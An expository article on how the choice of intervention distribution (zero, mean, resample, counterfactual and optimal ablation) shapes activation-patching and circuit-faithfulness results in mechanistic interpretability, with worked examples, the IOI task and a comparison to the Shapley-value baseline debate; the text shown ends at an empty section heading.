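# How the choice of intervention distribution affects interpretability findings

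## What an intervention distribution is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. In its most common experiment, a researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the values that one part has just computed, lets the run continue and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the part matters for that input. The *intervention distribution* is the distribution that supplies the replacement values. An appendix to *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) lists four usual choices: zeros, an average, the values from a noisy copy of the same input, and the values from a different input. Even for the same part of the same network on the same input, changing only the intervention distribution can change the size of the measured effect and even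 its sign.

### Activations, components and logits

Most of this research concerns transformer language models, which take in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At every token position the model keeps a long vector, the *residual stream*, which its layers update in turn. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions and consists of several *attention heads* that work side by side; the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the stream. If s(l) is the stream after layer l, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks, then

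s(l) = s(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

An *activation* is any value that the network computes between input and output. A *component* is the part whose activation the researcher replaces, such as one attention head, an MLP layer, a whole block, or a single direction in the space of activations. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model used in much of this work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so replacing each head individually takes 144 substitutions.

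The standard test case is *indirect object identification* (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of the parts of the network that determine that a name should come next.

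### The basic experiment

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with prompts about landmarks. The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces the output of one MLP layer with that layer's saved output from the Louvre run. The later layers compute as usual from the changed activations. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that MLP layer carried information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for every layer.

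In symbols, let x be the *clean input*, the input under study, and M(x) the chosen measure of the output, such as the logit difference. Let z(x) be the component's activation on x, and r the replacement. Then

effect = M(x, with z set to r) − M(x)

A negative effect means that the replacement lowered the measure. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, use this formula with r taken from a second prompt, average it over many prompt pairs, and keep only the absolute value, because they want to know how much a component matters, not in which direction. Their version excludes zeros and averages, since actual inputs may not produce those activations. They note that the effect can also be formulated in terms of distributions over activation values. This broader formulation covers every method below.

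The substitution can run in two directions. *Noising* puts activations from a *counterfactual input* (a paired input with a different correct answer, or without the relevant information) into a run on the clean input, and shows what breaks the behaviour. *Denoising* puts clean activations into a run on the counterfactual input, and shows what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can identify different components. If a later component needs correct signals from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong. If either signal is enough by itself, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

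### The standard replacements

A set of *reference inputs* and a rule that turns them into a replacement together determine an intervention distribution. Zero ablation is the limiting case that needs no reference inputs. The first four rows of the table follow the formulas of McGrath and colleagues, and the last follows *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). In the table, π(x) is the counterfactual input that belongs to x, P is the distribution of reference inputs, and E is an average.

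| Method | Replacement r | Does r depend on the clean input x? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | r = 0 | No |
| Mean ablation | r = E[z(x′)], averaged over x′ from P | No |
| Noise ablation | r = z(x + ε), with Gaussian noise ε of variance σ² on the input embeddings | Yes |
| Resample ablation | r = z(x′), for one random x′ from P | No |
| Counterfactual ablation | r = z(π(x)) | Yes |

Zero and mean ablation insert the same vector on every run, so their intervention distribution is a single point. Li and Janson's optimal ablation also uses a single point, the constant that minimises the network's expected loss on the task. Resample ablation inserts a vector that varies between runs, so the researcher has to average the effects over several draws. Noise ablation adds a free parameter, the noise level σ. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results are highly sensitive to σ, since the model may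 still find the right completion if the noise is slightly weaker than in the original studies.

Setting a component's output to zero is the easiest intervention to implement, but it has the weakest justification. Wang and colleagues call zero arbitrary because later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as if it were a constant. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

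Counterfactual ablation is the most targeted of the five, and its findings depend on how the paired inputs differ. For IOI, Wang and colleagues built *ABC prompts*, which fill the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so no answer is correct, but the prompt is still grammatical. Pairing each IOI sentence with an ABC prompt finds components that deal with names or with the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the pair instead keeps both names in place and changes only which of them gives the drink, the experiment traces the value and position of the indirect object but misses the components that detect repetition itself, since a name repeats in both sentences.

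The swap cannot reveal how the model uses information that the two inputs share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a programming task. The two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, but the name differed between pairs. Swapping activations within a pair therefore missed the whole mechanism that copies the variable name to the end of the prompt. Mean ablation did disturb that mechanism, because it replaces activations with their mean over many prompts with different variable names.

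Terminology varies between papers, which matters when comparing them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for the paired swap, which Li and Janson call "counterfactual ablation". Heimersheim and Nanda give "resample ablation" as another name for noising, while McGrath and colleagues use it to mean a random draw from the reference inputs.

### Averaging activations and averaging effects

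Mean and resample ablation can give different results even when they use the same reference inputs. Mean ablation averages the component's activations over those inputs and runs the network once on the average. Resample ablation runs the network on each activation separately and averages the outputs. If z is the component's activation and f is everything downstream of the component, mean ablation computes f(E[z]) and resample ablation computes E[f(z)].

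If f is linear, the output for the average activation equals the average output. Neural networks are nonlinear because they contain thresholds, normalisation steps, and attention weights that respond sharply to small changes. Near a threshold, the output for the average activation can be quite different from the average output. For example, averaging an activation that encodes "the answer is Mary" with one that encodes "the answer is Anne" may produce a vector that later layers don't process as any name, even though each original activation clearly encodes one.

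A second distinction explains why zero and mean ablation differ. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the activation of an attention head into two parts:

z(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average of z over the reference inputs, and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on input x. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). A head that adds nearly the same large vector on every prompt will therefore look important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the two ablations remove different things. Mean ablation preserves information that is constant across the reference inputs, since it is part of μ, and removes information that varies across them. Choosing a different set of reference inputs can therefore change both μ and δ(x), even though z(x) stays the same.

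### A worked example

Take a component whose activation is a single number z, and let the rest of the network compute

output = max(0, z − 2)

so that anything up to 2 gives an output of 0, and above 2 the output rises one for one. On the clean input z = 4, and the output is 2. Now compare two sets of reference inputs. On the first, the component takes the values 0 and 4 equally often; on the second, 4 and 6.

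| Reference values | Method | Value put in | Output | Change from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | Zero | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 and 4 | Mean | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 and 4 | Resample | 0 or 4 | 0 or 2, average 1 | −1 |
| 4 and 6 | Mean | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 and 6 | Resample | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4, average 3 | +1 |

With reference values 0 and 4, the measured effect is twice as large under mean ablation as under resample ablation. The mean, 2, falls exactly on the threshold, so the output is 0, while half of the resampled runs substitute a 4 and leave the output unchanged. Mean ablation matches zero ablation here only because of the threshold. Zero ablation removes the whole 4 and mean ablation removes only the deviation of 2, but the downstream step maps both results to 0.

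With reference values 4 and 6, the sign of the effect reverses. The mean is now 5, which is 1 above the clean value, so replacing the clean value with the mean raises the output. Mean and resample ablation give the same answer this time because both reference values are above the threshold, where the function is linear. Zero ablation still gives −2.

The component and the clean input are the same for both sets, but a researcher using the first would report that the component raises the output, while one using the second would report that it lowers the output. They are comparing the clean activation with different baselines, so a report of either result is incomplete unless it states the baseline.

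### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers also replace many activations at once. A *circuit* is a subset of components hypothesized to perform a task. To test it, researchers let the circuit's components compute as usual and ablate everything else. *Faithfulness* is how closely the ablated network reproduces the full network's behaviour. One common score is the share of the full network's logit difference that remains after ablation.

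Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. When they mean-ablated the other heads over ABC prompts, the average logit difference dropped by 0.46 from 3.56, leaving 87% of it. They left the MLP blocks intact, so the 87% describes the 26 heads together with those MLPs and with every other head held at its ABC average. Those fixed averages are themselves an intervention distribution. Because the test replaces most of the heads in the model, small biases in the individual replacements can add up.

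### What the phrase "mean ablation" leaves open

The term "mean ablation" specifies the rule but not the reference inputs. At least three decisions remain, and published studies differ on them.

The simplest difference between intervention distributions is the number of inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven ABC prompts per template. When Miller and colleagues increased that number, the measured faithfulness of the same circuit rose steadily. The average over a small set still contains information about the particular names in it. Other studies have used larger sets. For example, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) averages each head over 500 random examples from its dataset.

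A head computes an activation at every token position, so the researcher can either keep a separate mean for each position or pool all positions into one mean. Pooling discards whatever the head normally does at a particular position, such as marking the end of a sentence. Separate means avoid this only if each position plays the same role in every reference input. Across the IOI templates, the same position may hold a name in one template and a verb in another, so Wang and colleagues averaged each position separately within each template. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also takes one mean per position, over the corrupted inputs of its task.

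*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, where the examples in the prompt show sums that are one too high. It takes the mean for its ablation from only one position, the final equals sign, across 100 ordinary additions. The choice of replacement did not change the main result. Accuracy on the shifted sums fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100% under zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement specific to each example.

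Choosing which inputs to average over leaves the most room for error, because the choice determines what information the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues chose ABC prompts for this reason. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. The task depends on that information.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes how this went wrong in its own experiments. The prompts pair sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and ask the model to label a new sentence. The score is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The data file held each set of sentences several times in a row, once for each set of labels, and resample ablation took its replacement activations from the next prompt in the file. In one collection of prompts, the next prompt had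 the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the replacement activations carried the opposite answer. In another, it had the same sentences with a different pair of labels in the same arrangement, so the replacement activations could only help the model answer correctly. The mean used for ablation had a related fault, because it averaged over all the label pairs.

Gao and Gao then matched the reference inputs to the label set, keeping the hypothesis, the heads and the replacement rule the same. This reversed one result. For Qwen3-4B on the second collection, the circuit alone had appeared to score 0.49 higher than the full model, but with matched reference inputs it scored 0.28 lower than the full model's 0.55. The corresponding figures for two other models rose.

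Sometimes no well-matched set exists. *Thinking Sparks!* studies models that solve mathematics problems at length. The prompts differ in length and content, and the same token position can fall in different phases of the reasoning. In a pilot with position-by-position means, ablating five heads marked as reasoning heads cut the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five comparison heads. The study then switched to zero ablation, which it treats as a deliberately harsh test, and takes a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads when nothing replaces them.

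## Removing information and inserting information

Replacing an activation can damage a network's output in two ways. Later layers lose the information in the original activation, and the replacement may give them misleading information. Li and Janson call the first effect *deletion* and the second *spoofing*. They argue that spoofing accounts for most of the effect that zero, mean and resample ablation measure, and they designed optimal ablation to minimize it.

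### Deletion and spoofing

Spoofing takes two forms. A replacement can make the network process the input as if it were a different one. If a single component carries the name "Mary" to the later layers, and a researcher replaces its activation with one from a sentence about Anne, the network predicts "Anne". A replacement can also contradict what other components carry. If several heads carry the name and the researcher changes only one, the later layers receive "Anne" from that head and "Mary" from the rest. If no training input produced that combination, training never shaped the network's response to it, and the output can become incoherent.

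Li and Janson separate deletion from spoofing with a classifier that has two inputs, x and x′, and two labels. The classifier gives the probabilities (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′, and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated network's probabilities are from the full network's. It is zero when they match, and infinite when the ablated network gives zero probability to a label that has nonzero probability under the full network.

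If the component's information were missing, a sensible classifier would output (0.5, 0.5), for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from x′ during a run on x, the classifier outputs (0, 1) and the loss is infinite. The component distinguishes the same two inputs in both cases, so deletion can't explain the difference in loss. The inserted activation is an ordinary one from a real input, x′, so drawing replacements from real inputs doesn't prevent spoofing.

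A developer could avoid the problem by training the network to treat a particular value as "no information". *Dropout*, a training method that randomly sets activations to zero, has roughly this effect, so zero ablation measures deletion fairly accurately in networks trained with it. But retraining produces a different network from the one under study. Li and Janson add that dropout encourages redundancy, because the network has to work with parts missing, and redundancy makes it harder to trace a behaviour to particular components.

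### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the clean input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. Noise and counterfactual ablation are *partial*, because their replacements depend on the clean input. "Total" is relative to a task, since even an independent replacement may carry information that all the task's inputs share.

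Partial ablation removes less information in order to reduce spoofing. When a counterfactual prompt matches the clean prompt at nearly every token, its activations contradict little of the information in the other components. Such pairs are easy to build for IOI but not for every behaviour. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so a position-by-position swap would replace the activation for "city" with the one for "a".

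### The constant with the lowest loss

Optimal ablation starts from a question: what is the best performance the network could have achieved on the task without this component? Let L(a) be the average loss over the task's inputs when the researcher fixes the component's activation at a constant a:

L(a) = E[ KL( full network on x ‖ network on x with z set to a ) ]

The optimal constant a\* is the value of a that minimises L(a). The *loss gap* of an ablation is the ablated network's average loss minus the full network's. The full network's loss is its divergence from itself, which is zero, so the loss gap of optimal ablation is L(a\*).

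No total ablation has a smaller gap. The proof takes four steps.

1. Let R be the replacement under some total ablation. R may be random, as in resample ablation. The loss gap is the average loss over both the inputs and the draws of R.
2. R is independent of the input, so looking only at runs where R = a leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The average loss over those runs is L(a).
3. The full loss gap is therefore E[L(R)], an average of values of L.
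4. None of those values is below L(a\*), so their average can't be either. Hence E[L(R)] ≥ L(a\*).

Step 2 fails for partial ablation. If R depends on x, the runs with R = a contain a particular selection of inputs, and a replacement matched to those inputs could achieve a lower loss than any single constant.

The worked example from the previous section shows how the optimal constant can differ from the mean. The component's value z is 0 or 4 equally often, and the rest of the network computes max(0, z − 2), so the normal outputs are 0 and 2. We use the squared difference from the normal output as the loss to keep the arithmetic simple.

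| Replacement | Output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Mean (2) | 0 | 2 |
| Resample (0 or 4) | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| Optimal (3) | 1 | 1 |

The optimal constant is 3 because it puts the output halfway between the two normal outputs. Zero and mean ablation both make the network output 0, which is wrong half the time, and resample ablation gives the wrong output on half its draws. If the downstream computation were linear, the mean would be the best constant under squared loss. Li and Janson prove a version of this for vector activations and present optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

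No formula gives a\* in a real network, so Li and Janson search for it by stochastic gradient descent. They start from the component's mean activation on the task and run the network on a small batch of inputs with that constant in place. They then compute how the loss changes with each coordinate of the constant, adjust the constant slightly to lower the loss, and repeat. The network's weights stay fixed. The search may not find the best constant, in which case the measured gap is larger than the true minimum.

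### Loss gaps on the IOI task

Li and Janson compared six replacements on IOI in GPT-2 small, ablating each attention head and MLP block in turn. They used counterfactual ablation as the benchmark, reasoning that its closely matched prompts made it the best earlier estimate of deletion. "Counterfactual mean" in the table is the average activation over the counterfactual prompts.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
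|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

For the median component, choosing a better constant removes two thirds of the gap under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation. None of these constants depends on the input, so the larger gaps under mean and zero ablation can't come from deleting more information. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing.

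Optimal ablation's ranking of the components is also the closest to counterfactual ablation's. The two methods agree less on the sizes of the gaps. The gaps are close for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

Some of the excess under mean and resample ablation comes from how Li and Janson applied them. The IOI prompts follow several templates, so resampling often replaces the activation at a name with the activation at an unrelated word. Li and Janson also averaged activations at each token position across templates, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged within each template. In a second task, Greater-Than, the prompts all follow the pattern of "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with digits above 12. Circuits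 that Li and Janson optimised for resample ablation had a loss of 1.779 on IOI and 0.056 on Greater-Than. The tasks differ in other ways too, but Li and Janson attribute the discrepancy to the templates. The 17.7% in the table probably overstates the spoofing that resample ablation would cause if it carefully matched each activation with one from a corresponding word.

### Circuits under optimal ablation

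The choice of replacement has a larger effect when researchers ablate most of the network at once. Li and Janson searched for circuits in a graph of GPT-2 small with 32,491 edges, each connecting one component's output to another's input. The search algorithm learns a probability of keeping each edge, and under optimal ablation it learns the replacement constants at the same time. They fitted only one constant per component for all token positions, while the competing replacements varied by position.

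At 1,000 edges on IOI, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. So a small part of the network appears to explain far more of the behaviour when the rest is held at well-chosen constants.

The choice of replacement also changes how manually found circuits compare with automatically found ones. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the manual IOI circuit. Under the other replacements, automatically found circuits with fewer edges than the manual one had 84–85% lower loss. On Greater-Than, the reductions were 42% under optimal ablation and 70–84% under the others. Li and Janson argue that this supports their measure, because circuits built on a thorough study of the mechanism ought to score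 well. That is plausible, but it assumes that the manual circuits are nearly right, which a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

### Is this the canonical replacement?

Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as canonical in a certain sense. The proof supports a narrower claim, that the optimal gap measures how well the network could do without a component's input-specific information. It can't establish that this is the right thing to measure. A researcher who wants to know whether a head detects repeated names needs a replacement that changes the repetition and little else, and the lowest-loss constant isn't designed for that. Li and Janson concede that there may be no rigorous way to single out one measure of importance as correct.

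The optimal gap is also only an approximate measure of deletion. It can be too large, because some components may have no neutral value. If a component always sends a strong, exact signal, any constant will indicate some particular input to the later layers. The gap can also be too small, because a well-chosen constant might activate a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it's unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many such mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

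The constant may be an activation that no input produces. In the worked example, the component only takes the values 0 and 4, but the optimal constant is 3. The section on activations outside the natural distribution discusses whether such values make a measurement untrustworthy. A constant also removes all variation, which a network may depend on to perform well. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports this as an objection to mean ablation, and it also applies to a constant found by gradient descent.

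A low optimal gap still shows that the network can do the task with the component frozen, even if the gap under mean ablation is high. But a network may be able to manage without a component it normally uses, for instance because another component can do the same job.

The most practical worry is that fitted constants make a circuit look better than it is. With enough adjustable values, ablation could begin to resemble fine-tuning, with the constants performing part of the task. Li and Janson tested this by fitting constants for random circuits of 400–500 edges on IOI. The random circuits had an average loss of 2.723, compared with 0.176 for the optimised circuit. On Greater-Than, the losses were 0.900 and 0.029. They stopped fitting after 200 batches instead of 10,000, but found on a smaller sample that more training improved the random circuits only slightly. Fitted constants evidently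 can't make an arbitrary set of edges do the task, but the test doesn't show whether they can hide a smaller fault in a circuit that is mostly right.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) offers some evidence that they can. It tested whether circuits reproduce the full model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and jointly fitted all the constants outside each circuit to minimise the KL divergence. This helped some circuits for Docstring, another standard test task, but large disagreements remained on IOI. Restoring missing parts worked much better. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to an IOI circuit raised agreement on the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%.

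Low loss can also be misleading under the ordinary replacements. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size whose behaviour on held-out inputs could be checked. In one test network, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.5% of candidate pairs under resampling, 9.9% under mean ablation and 18.2% under zero ablation.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the ablation used to find it matches the one used to test it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used a fast gradient approximation to find circuits with counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation, then tested them all with counterfactual ablation. Its score measures the distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes, so lower is better. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the counterfactual circuits scored 0.03, the mean circuits 0.29 and the optimal circuits 0.30, compared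 with 0.75 for random circuits.

*MIB* describes this result as expected, because the counterfactual circuits were found under conditions closer to those of the test. In the larger Qwen-2.5, the three scores were nearly equal, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. The benchmark also includes a small network trained to implement a known IOI circuit, so researchers can compare the edges directly with the true ones, without replacing anything at test time. On this network the order reversed slightly, with mean ablation scoring 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

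*MIB* only partly tests Li and Janson's method. Because computing power was limited, it fitted the constants first and then searched for circuits, instead of learning both together. *MIB* also reports that optimal ablation becomes intractable as models grow.

### The same dispute over input features

Researchers who attribute predictions to input features had already argued over how to remove a feature. Much of that debate concerns the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. To explain a prediction, a researcher starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and credits each with the change in the model's expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

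The model needs a value for every feature, including those not yet revealed. The researcher can draw the missing features from their *marginal distribution*, which is how they vary across the whole dataset, regardless of the revealed ones. The researcher can also draw them from their *conditional distribution*, which is how they vary among cases that share the revealed values. Suppose a model predicts health from height and weight, and the researcher reveals that someone is two metres tall. Drawing from the marginal distribution may give that person the weight of a small child, while drawing from the conditional distribution gives them the weight of a tall person.

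Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal rule with a minimal example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model has two inputs but uses only the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both inputs are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are as follows.

| Revealed | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
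| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, revealing x₂ first raises the expected output by 1/2, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂. Revealing x₂ after x₁ changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two effects, 1/4, even though the model's output does not depend on x₂. Under the marginal rule, its Shapley value is zero.

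Janzing and colleagues justify the marginal rule causally. The inputs to a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world quantities they describe. Setting one input by hand leaves the others as they were, so the others should keep their ordinary joint distribution. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, defined them by the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an easier approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule is the correct method.

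They also ran experiments on linear models, where the marginal rule came closer to the true contributions. This comparison was bound to favour the marginal rule, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its deviation from the mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, yet the conditional rule credited the other seven as well. The rule was also fragile when they applied it directly to the training data. If every patient has a unique value on every feature, revealing any one feature identifies the patient, and all ten features receive equal credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to make the values unique.

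Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to take the values of missing features from a single *baseline* input, as counterfactual ablation does with activations. They prove that the resulting Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy a list of reasonable conditions, including that unused features get no credit. As in Li and Janson's proof, the uniqueness depends on a prior choice, because the researcher still has to pick the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi also admit that the method can create unrealistic inputs, such as a photograph with some pixels blacked out.

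Defenders of the conditional rule mainly complain that the marginal rule uses unrealistic inputs. *shapr* (2025) objects that the marginal rule evaluates models on implausible combinations of features that never occurred in training, where the output has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that marginal and baseline methods overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of the statistics of the data. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), some researchers hold that only the conditional rule is consistent with the axioms of probability. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes a third proposal, which accounts for the causal relations among the features and splits each feature's total effect into a direct and an indirect part.

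Neither side won the dispute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional rule standard but notes that its distribution is usually unknown, so researchers have to approximate it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the marginal and conditional rules suit different purposes. They first trained a model to predict loan defaults and asked which rule's explanations would help applicants most. Setting an applicant's top-ranked features to their averages lowered the predicted risk much more when the ranking came from the marginal rule. The conditional rule gave credit to features that the model didn't use, so changing them didn't affect the prediction.

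Their second example concerned gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional rule recovered more of those 40 than the marginal rule did. The fitted model had kept only some of each group of correlated genes, so an explanation faithful to the model missed genes that mattered in the data. When they switched to a type of model that spreads weight across correlated genes, the marginal rule also did better. They also point out that crediting unused features can expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute its developers had excluded.

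Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a particular network, so Chen and colleagues' reasoning supports using the marginal rule. For activations, the equivalent of that rule is resample ablation. The defenders' objection also applies to resample ablation, because an implausible combination of activations is the second form of spoofing.

The conditional rule works poorly inside a network, however. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the value of x₂ fixes the value of x₁, so drawing x₁ conditionally on x₂ returns the original x₁. Li and Janson observe that a network's activations are nearly always like this, because the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron. A replacement conditioned on all the others would be almost identical to the original activation, and every component would appear unimportant. Counterfactual ablation avoids this by holding only part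 of the input fixed. In an IOI sentence, for example, it keeps the template and changes the names.

For the same reason, almost any replacement that changes a component creates a combination of activations that the network would practically never produce. Li and Janson therefore don't require the combination to be natural. Spoofing depends on how the later layers process it. An unnatural vector causes no spoofing if those layers process it exactly as they would the original, but an ordinary activation from the wrong sentence can change the answer.

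## How the rest of the network changes the measured effect

A replacement changes one component and leaves every other route through the network carrying the original input. Later layers combine the replacement with what those routes carry, so the measured effect depends partly on both. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) proves that, for counterfactual ablation, a noising effect equals the matching denoising effect plus an *interaction effect*, which depends jointly on the component and the rest of the network.

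### The four runs

The network can run on either the clean input x or the counterfactual input x′, and the component's activation can come from either one, which gives four possible runs. Y(p, q) is the score when the network runs on p and the component's activation comes from q.

| Run | Network reads | Component's activation comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | x | x | Y(x, x) |
| Noising | x | x′ | Y(x, x′) |
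| Denoising | x′ | x | Y(x′, x) |
| Counterfactual | x′ | x′ | Y(x′, x′) |

The noising effect is how much noising lowers the score, and the denoising effect is how much denoising raises it. Both are positive when the clean activation helps, which is the opposite sign from the general formula in the first section.

noising effect = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′)

denoising effect = Y(x′, x) − Y(x′, x′)

The interaction is the first minus the second:

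interaction = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′) − Y(x′, x) + Y(x′, x′)

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. In causal mediation analysis, the field of statistics behind these definitions, the noising effect is called the *natural indirect effect* and the denoising effect is called the *pure indirect effect*. Some statisticians also call the denoising effect the "natural indirect effect", so a researcher who reports a natural indirect effect may have measured either one.

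The identity is simple algebra and holds for any network. In a transformer, the interaction is rarely zero because of the residual stream. A head's output is added to the stream, along with the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these other contributions the *bypass*. An MLP block also has a bypass, because the stream it reads continues past it unchanged. Later layers receive only the sum of a component's output and its bypass. The bypass carries the clean input in a noising run and the counterfactual input in a denoising run, so in denoising the score can change only through the component.

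Three small computations show how the interaction can change the measured effect. Let the component contribute h and the bypass contribute r, each equal to 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input.

| Downstream computation | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: max(0, h + r − 1) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Needs either: min(1, h + r) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
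| Adds them: h + r | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are the cases from Heimersheim and Nanda in which one direction of patching misses a component. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern to sort the connections in a circuit. It labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the OR connections into a component almost always came from heads with the same function, and the AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. But if one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label.

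### How large the interaction can be

The noising effect is the change in the score as the component moves from its counterfactual to its clean activation while the bypass stays clean. The denoising effect is the same change while the bypass stays counterfactual. The interaction is thus a change in a change, which a second derivative measures. Let Δh be the difference between the component's outputs on the two inputs, and Δr the difference between the bypass contributions. If the score is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

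interaction = Δhᵀ H Δr

|interaction| ≤ ‖Δh‖ × ‖Δr‖ × K

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. K is the greatest curvature of the downstream computation in that parallelogram. The bound applies to models like GPT-2 because their softmax, normalisation and activation functions are smooth. The first two toy computations have kinks, so the identity holds for them but the bound does not.

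Counterfactual inputs close to the original make both Δh and Δr smaller. If K stays the same, halving both differences cuts the bound to a quarter. The interaction is zero if changing the input leaves the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero for any pair of inputs if the downstream computation is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum), because the component then adds the same amount to the score whatever the bypass carries.

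Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects the interaction in six IOI heads by gradually moving each head's replacement from its clean activation to its counterfactual one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

The decomposition applies only when some input produces the replacement activation. No input corresponds to the average activation used in mean ablation, so there is no counterfactual run to denoise and this interaction is undefined. Mean and zero ablation still combine a new activation with original values on the paths that bypass it, but this formula can't split either ablation's effect into two parts.

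### Two rankings of the same heads

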